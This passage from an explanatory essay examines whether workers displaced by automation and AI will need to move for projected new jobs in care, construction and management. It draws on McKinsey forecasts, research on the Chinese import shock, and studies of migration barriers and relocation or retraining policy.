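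The overlap affects how to read the 76 percent, because automation can raise the on-site share of growing jobs without creating any on-site work. In the example with 15 more care aides and five more accountants, 75 percent of the added jobs are on site. If software eliminates five accounting jobs, accounting stops growing and the share rises to 100 percent, even though the number of added aides is still 15.

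## Where the new jobs will be and whether workers will move

McKinsey estimates that about 76 percent of growing jobs are on site, but that doesn't show how many people will have to relocate. That depends on how far the new jobs are from the people who lose their old ones. A cashier in Ohio whose next job is on site may find it ten minutes from her house.

Ramírez and colleagues name location as a possible obstacle, but the summary and introduction of *Workforce in motion* give no forecast for any state, city or county. The four conditions that McKinsey uses to grade pathways also don't include distance, so a clerk in Maine could have a "direct" pathway to an occupation that is growing mainly in Arizona.

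### Care near patients, building in clusters

Care jobs should appear in almost every county, because an aide has to go where the client lives. Rural areas need more care per resident than cities do, because about one in five people there is over 65, compared with about one in six elsewhere. A town that loses clerks and cashiers will usually have a growing number of people who need help at home.

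Funding for that help is less certain. Rural hospitals and home care agencies depend heavily on Medicare and Medicaid, and more than 100 rural hospitals have closed or stopped admitting patients since 2010. Specialist care has also moved towards large city hospitals. Jobs for aides should therefore be more evenly spread than the better-paid jobs for nurses and technicians.

Data centres cluster much more, with the world's largest concentration in Northern Virginia and many others in Dallas, Phoenix, Atlanta and Columbus, Ohio. Developers of the biggest new sites look for cheap land and a large power supply, and often find them in places with few workers. Richland Parish in Louisiana has only about 20,000 residents, including children and pensioners, so most of the thousands of people building Meta's data centre there have to come from elsewhere.

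Management jobs are mainly in cities. Richard Florida, the urbanist Gioino interviewed about the projection, said manual work is found almost everywhere while cognitive work "tends to concentrate in big cities". If he is right, the best-paid of the new jobs McKinsey projects will be the hardest to reach from a small town.

Pay affects how far people can reasonably commute. An aide on $17 an hour earns $136 in an eight-hour day. At 70 cents a mile, roughly the full cost of running a car, a 60-mile round trip would take $42 of that, or 31 percent. The same trip would cost an electrician on $30 an hour about 18 percent of a day's pay. Low-paid jobs have to be close to home to be worth taking, and many of the new low-paid care jobs probably will be.

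### A calculation for two counties

Suppose Mill County and Port County together lose 1,000 jobs and gain 1,000 new ones. Both counties and all the numbers are invented.

| | Mill County | Port County |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lost jobs | 60 percent | 40 percent |
| Share of new jobs | 35 percent | 65 percent |
| Difference | 25 points | 25 points |

The smallest share of displaced workers who must move or commute is half the sum of the differences:

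½ × (|60 − 35| + |40 − 65|) = 25 percent

Mill County has 600 displaced workers and 350 new jobs, so at least 250 people have to look for work in Port County, which has 250 jobs to spare. The formula halves the sum because it would otherwise count each of these people twice, once as a surplus worker in Mill County and once as a spare job in Port County.

The real number could be higher. If 150 of Mill County's new jobs are for nurses and no displaced worker there can qualify in time, only 200 of the 600 can find work locally. The other 400 have to look in Port County, which has only 250 spare jobs, so 150 of them have no job in either county until they retrain.

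The minimum number of workers who would have to look elsewhere could also be lower, because McKinsey projects more job growth than displacement. With 1,500 new jobs in the same proportions, Mill County would gain 525, and only 75 of its workers would have to look elsewhere. But school leavers and immigrants would also be applicants. If they took a third of the new jobs in each county, 350 would remain in Mill County and 650 in Port County, and the minimum would again be 250.

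The result also depends on the size of the areas. The 250 people can commute if the counties are 20 miles apart, but have to move if the distance is 400 miles. Economists therefore often use commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. A calculation by state would miss every move within a state.

### McKinsey's 2019 forecast for cities and counties

*The future of work in America*, a 2019 report by the McKinsey Global Institute, forecast where jobs would be. The institute sorted more than 3,000 counties and 315 cities into 13 types by economic health, industries, workforce and other features, then modelled job growth to 2030 for each type.

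McKinsey expected 25 large or fast-growing cities and their outer suburbs, which had 44 percent of the population, to get about 60 percent of net job growth. Rural areas and struggling small cities had 20 percent of jobs but might get as little as 3 percent of the growth.

| Type of place | Projected job growth by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Small cities with strong economies, such as Bend, Oregon | 15 percent |
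| Retirement destinations | 15 percent |
| College towns | 11 percent |
| Rural counties with tourism, mining or energy | 3 percent |
| About 1,100 other rural counties | 1 percent |
| About 970 distressed rural counties | −3 percent |

Apart from the distressed counties, even the slow-growing types of place in that forecast would have enough new jobs for their displaced workers, because a place with net job growth gains more jobs than it loses. Individual towns could still fall short, and the new jobs might require skills that those workers lack.

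County data since 2019 only partly fit the forecast. After a decade of rural population loss, more people moved into rural counties than out in the early 2020s, according to Census Bureau estimates. Los Angeles County and Cook County, which includes Chicago, lost residents. New York City took more than three years to return to its pre-pandemic employment level. Texas and Florida together added about 2 million payroll jobs between early 2020 and late 2024, roughly a third of the national increase. Some of that growth was in cities McKinsey had expected to thrive, such as Austin.

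The population figures make the largest cities look less certain to lead job growth, though they don't refute the jobs forecast, because people can move to a county without working there. The McKinsey Global Institute noted that in the years before 2019, more Americans were already leaving the biggest cities than moving to them, and immigration made up the difference. If immigration stays as low as it was in 2025, some of those cities could be short of workers even where employers want to expand.

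AI has also changed which places look most exposed. In 2019 the institute's researchers identified 512 counties where automation could displace more than a quarter of workers, and 429 of them were rural. In Washington, DC, and Durham, North Carolina, the share who could be displaced was just over 20 percent. In 2025 Muro, Methkupally and Kinder of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, found nearly the reverse for generative AI, with exposure highest in cities with a lot of office work, such as San Jose and Washington. If job losses followed that pattern, more of the displaced clerks would live near where management jobs are growing.

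### Rural work and racial gaps in the November 2026 study

EconoTimes reported that in the follow-up study by the McKinsey Institute for Economic Mobility, physical tasks took up 34 percent of rural workers' hours and 28 percent of urban workers', a difference of about two and a half hours in a 40-hour week. Since the robots that could do these tasks will probably spread more slowly than software, rural workers may have slightly longer to adjust.

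The researchers expected employers to automate a similar share of work in rural and urban areas, but they expected the effects to differ because rural and urban workers do different jobs. For example, rural workers hold 28 percent of jobs as mail carriers and dishwashers, while rural areas and struggling small cities together had no more than a fifth of all employment in 2019.

Racial gaps have a similar cause. Black workers are overrepresented in all six occupations with the steepest projected declines. They hold 37 percent of mail sorting and processing jobs, where McKinsey expects demand to fall by more than half by 2035. Gioino reported that Latino workers hold 43 percent of hand packing jobs, 2.3 times their share of the workforce.

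Projected growth in hours also differs by racial group. If each group keeps its present mix of jobs, growth is projected to be lowest for Latino workers, at 1.4 percent by 2035. The Latino workforce has been growing far faster than 1.4 percent a decade, largely because it is young. Many young Latinos will therefore need to enter occupations where few of their parents worked, or move to places where their parents' occupations are still growing.

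### Why fewer Americans move

The share of Americans who moved to a different county or state fell from 6.1 percent in 1990 to 3.6 percent in 2017, according to the McKinsey Global Institute. At the 1990 rate, about 8 million more people would have moved in 2017. People who left rural areas or weaker cities usually went to similar places rather than the fastest-growing ones.

Part of the decline may be harmless. The economists Greg Kaplan and Sam Schulhofer-Wohl argued that pay for the same occupation had become more similar across the country, and that people could learn about distant places without moving there first. A bookkeeper who would earn the same in Denver as in Dayton has less reason to move. This explanation is less reassuring if bookkeeping jobs are declining in both cities.

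Housing costs keep many lower-paid people away from the places with the best wages. Peter Ganong and Daniel Shoag compared lawyers and janitors in the New York area with those in the Deep South. In 1960 both groups had more money left after paying for housing in New York. By 2010 that was still true of lawyers, but janitors had less left in New York than in the South. Most of the workers McKinsey expects to change occupation are closer in pay to janitors than to lawyers.

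Homeowners who borrowed at low rates have another reason to stay. A family that borrowed $250,000 over 30 years at 3 percent pays $1,054 a month. The same loan at 6.5 percent costs $1,580, so moving to an equally expensive house would cost about $6,300 more a year. Julia Fonseca and Lu Liu found that homeowners become about 9 percent less likely to move when the gap between current rates and their own rate widens by one percentage point. They also found that owners with low-rate mortgages responded less to job opportunities that required moving. Renters don't face this problem, and many low-wage workers rent, so mortgage rates probably deter clerks with 20 years' service more than young shop staff.

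Some of the growing occupations require state licences, which may discourage workers from moving. Janna Johnson and Morris Kleiner found that people in occupations with a state-specific licensing exam were 36 percent less likely to move between states than people in other occupations. They found no such gap for occupations with a national exam. Recognising licences across states may not be enough to increase mobility. About 40 states now accept one another's nursing licences, but a study of the agreement's earlier years by Christina DePasquale and Kevin Stange found that nurses did not become more mobile.

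A displaced clerk usually has no licence to lose by moving. State licensing rules mainly restrict nurses and electricians who are already qualified. That could help the clerk, because a hospital that can't easily recruit nurses from the next state has more reason to train local people.

Family ties are harder to measure in dollars. A cashier whose mother looks after her children would have to pay for childcare in a new city, and she couldn't look after her mother later. Such ties may explain why people respond so little to higher wages elsewhere. Sprung-Keyser, Hendren and Porter (2022) found in *The Radius of Economic Opportunity* that 80 percent of young adults live less than 100 miles from where they grew up. The distances are shorter for Black and Hispanic young adults and for those from low-income families.

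They also studied what happened when some areas recovered from the 2008 recession faster than others. If annual wages in a commuting zone rose by about $1,600, some people moved in and fewer left, but about 99 percent of the extra pay went to people who would have lived there anyway. Young adults are normally the most mobile workers, so a 50-year-old secretary is unlikely to respond more to higher wages than they do.

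### What happened to places and people after Chinese imports rose

The best American evidence on whether workers move when jobs disappear comes from the rise of Chinese imports after 2000. In 2013 David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that the factory towns hurt by those imports had suffered lasting falls in employment, although economists had expected workers to move away. With two co-authors, they have since followed the same places and their workers to 2019.

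Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, linked employers' payroll records to census data to track where people worked in 2000 and what they did afterwards. They measured each commuting zone's exposure to Chinese imports by how fast those imports grew in the industries it specialised in. American demand could also have driven that growth, so they used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the effect of China's own growth.

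The table compares a commuting zone whose exposure is one standard deviation above average with a zone of average exposure. The job figures are per 100 working-age residents in 2000.

| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate (percentage points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

Exposed places lost about one manufacturing job in seven, and for ten years growth in other jobs didn't make up for the loss. They then recovered strongly and had more jobs in 2019 than they would have had with average exposure. The share of adults in work was still lower, though the 2019 estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The number of jobs could rise while the share of adults in work stayed lower because the working-age population of exposed places grew by an extra 3 to 5 percent.

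Of the 3.5 additional jobs outside manufacturing, about 2.4 went to people who had been under 18 in 2000. Most of the rest went to adults without a recorded job in 2000, many of them immigrants whose first American job was outside manufacturing. These two groups were more likely than existing workers to be women, graduates, immigrants or US-born Hispanics. Former factory workers took only about 0.2 of the 3.5 jobs.

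More than half of the gains were in health and education, including hospitals, nursing homes and schools. Most of the rest were in shops and restaurants. About 60 percent of the net increase was in the lowest-paid third of jobs.

Autor and colleagues also followed people who worked in manufacturing in 2000. By 2010, the employment rate of those in exposed places had fallen about one percentage point more than elsewhere, and most of that gap had closed by 2019. But these workers were less likely to reach well-paid work. The highest earners largely recovered, while those who started in the lowest-paid third did worst.

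They also moved less than similar workers in other places. In 2019, 1.6 fewer out of every 100 had a job in another commuting zone, and 2.5 more had a local job outside manufacturing. Some may have lacked the money to move or depended on family nearby. Local housing had become cheaper and benefits were available, which made it easier to stay. The towns they might have moved to had often lost factories too. The data can't show which of these reasons mattered most.

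Employers reduced manufacturing employment largely by not replacing workers who left. The fall in young people starting factory jobs accounts for 56 percent of the decline to 2019. Payroll data already show a similar pattern in occupations exposed to AI among young workers, who are at the age when moving is easiest.

The recovery of exposed places somewhat supports McKinsey's projection of growth in care. Autor and colleagues suggest that as former factory workers retired where they were, Social Security and Medicare brought in outside money that paid for local healthcare, and the healthcare workers then needed schools for their children. If they are right, the same process would work equally well in a town that had lost its call centre.

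The timing is much less encouraging, because most of the rapid job growth came after 2014, more than a decade after the losses began. A town whose office jobs disappear in 2029 could follow the same path and still have too few jobs in 2035.

AI is likely to affect more people than Chinese imports did, but its effects are likely to be less concentrated geographically. Acemoglu, Autor and three co-authors estimated that Chinese competition cost the US 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. McKinsey's 11 million is about five times that. Offices and shops exist everywhere, so few towns would lose a third of their jobs at once, as some furniture towns did. But workers would also have fewer unaffected places to move to.

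### Richard Florida's more hopeful view

Florida told Gioino that people are willing to move for opportunity, even to places whose politics they dislike. He gave the example of Canadians who leave Toronto for Miami because of its low taxes and economic opportunity. People who have moved to Nashville, where he teaches, tell him they save a large part of their income. He also thinks technology now lets people spread out in a way he didn't foresee in 2002.

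People move to Miami and Nashville in large numbers, which shows that attractive cities can draw people in. But someone who can move from Toronto to Florida for lower taxes probably has savings and may have a portable job. A hand packer in Ohio is in a very different position. In the research on Chinese imports, people whose work had disappeared moved less than others.

He also pointed out that Americans have been through larger shifts, from farms to factories and from factories to services. He said 50 or 60 percent of people used to work in manufacturing, but its share of payroll jobs never reached 40 percent, even during the Second World War. The move off the land took generations, and much of it happened when farmers' children found other work. This history suggests that the country will adapt, but it doesn't show that a 50-year-old clerk will be able to do so by 2035.

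### Helping people move or bringing work to them

In 2019 the McKinsey Global Institute suggested relocation payments or tax credits, along with more affordable housing in fast-growing cities. Its researchers also thought that simply telling people to leave struggling places ignored how much they would be giving up.

Relocation payments can help people who want to move. In Germany, Marco Caliendo, Steffen Künn and Robert Mahlstedt found that unemployed people who moved with a subsidy got better-paid and more stable jobs. The US programme for workers displaced by trade offered to pay most of their moving costs, but very few accepted. Any such scheme pays some people who would have moved anyway. If 100 families each receive $10,000 and 80 would have moved without the money, each additional move costs $50,000.

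Practical help may matter as much as money. In an experiment in Seattle, families with housing vouchers got help finding a flat, dealing with landlords and paying a deposit. The share who moved to neighbourhoods with better prospects for children rose from 15 to 53 percent. However, those families stayed in the Seattle area, within reach of their jobs and relatives.

Subsidies to employers are more wasteful. Timothy Bartik of the Upjohn Institute, which studies employment, estimates that incentives change the location decisions of between 2 and 25 percent of the firms that receive them. If the figure is 10 percent, a subsidy of $20,000 a job costs $200,000 for each job that would not have come without it. Bartik still favours creating jobs in distressed places, because more of them go to people who would otherwise be out of work. But he prefers services such as customised training to tax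 breaks.

Large public investments can have lasting effects. Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, which built dams and roads in a poor region from the 1930s. Manufacturing there kept growing long after the subsidies ended, although losses elsewhere offset part of the gain. Autor and colleagues note that little research has tested whether such policies help places hit by imports, and they expect the benefits to be mixed. New jobs would help existing workers who are unlikely to leave, but would also attract young people and immigrants from elsewhere.

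The evidence for training people where they live is somewhat better. Benjamin Hyman found that workers who received retraining and other support under the US trade programme earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who didn't, though the yearly advantage faded by the end. Programmes that train people for particular local industries have raised earnings by more than 10 percent in several randomised trials. These programmes usually screen applicants, so the results may not apply to everyone who loses a job.

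Kutcher and Catlin recommend that colleges base their courses on what growing occupations require, and publish what their graduates earn. A rural college could do this for nursing assistants with some confidence that local employers will be hiring. But the McKinsey Global Institute warned in 2019 that no amount of retraining makes up for a lack of economic activity, and some distressed counties will have few employers to train people for.

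Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) recommends targeted, adaptable policies because AI will affect workers unevenly. The kind of help should also depend on how long the work will last. Paying to move a family can make sense for a care job that may continue for decades. Paying for travel and temporary housing makes more sense for an electrician on a two-year data centre project, since the next site may be in another state.
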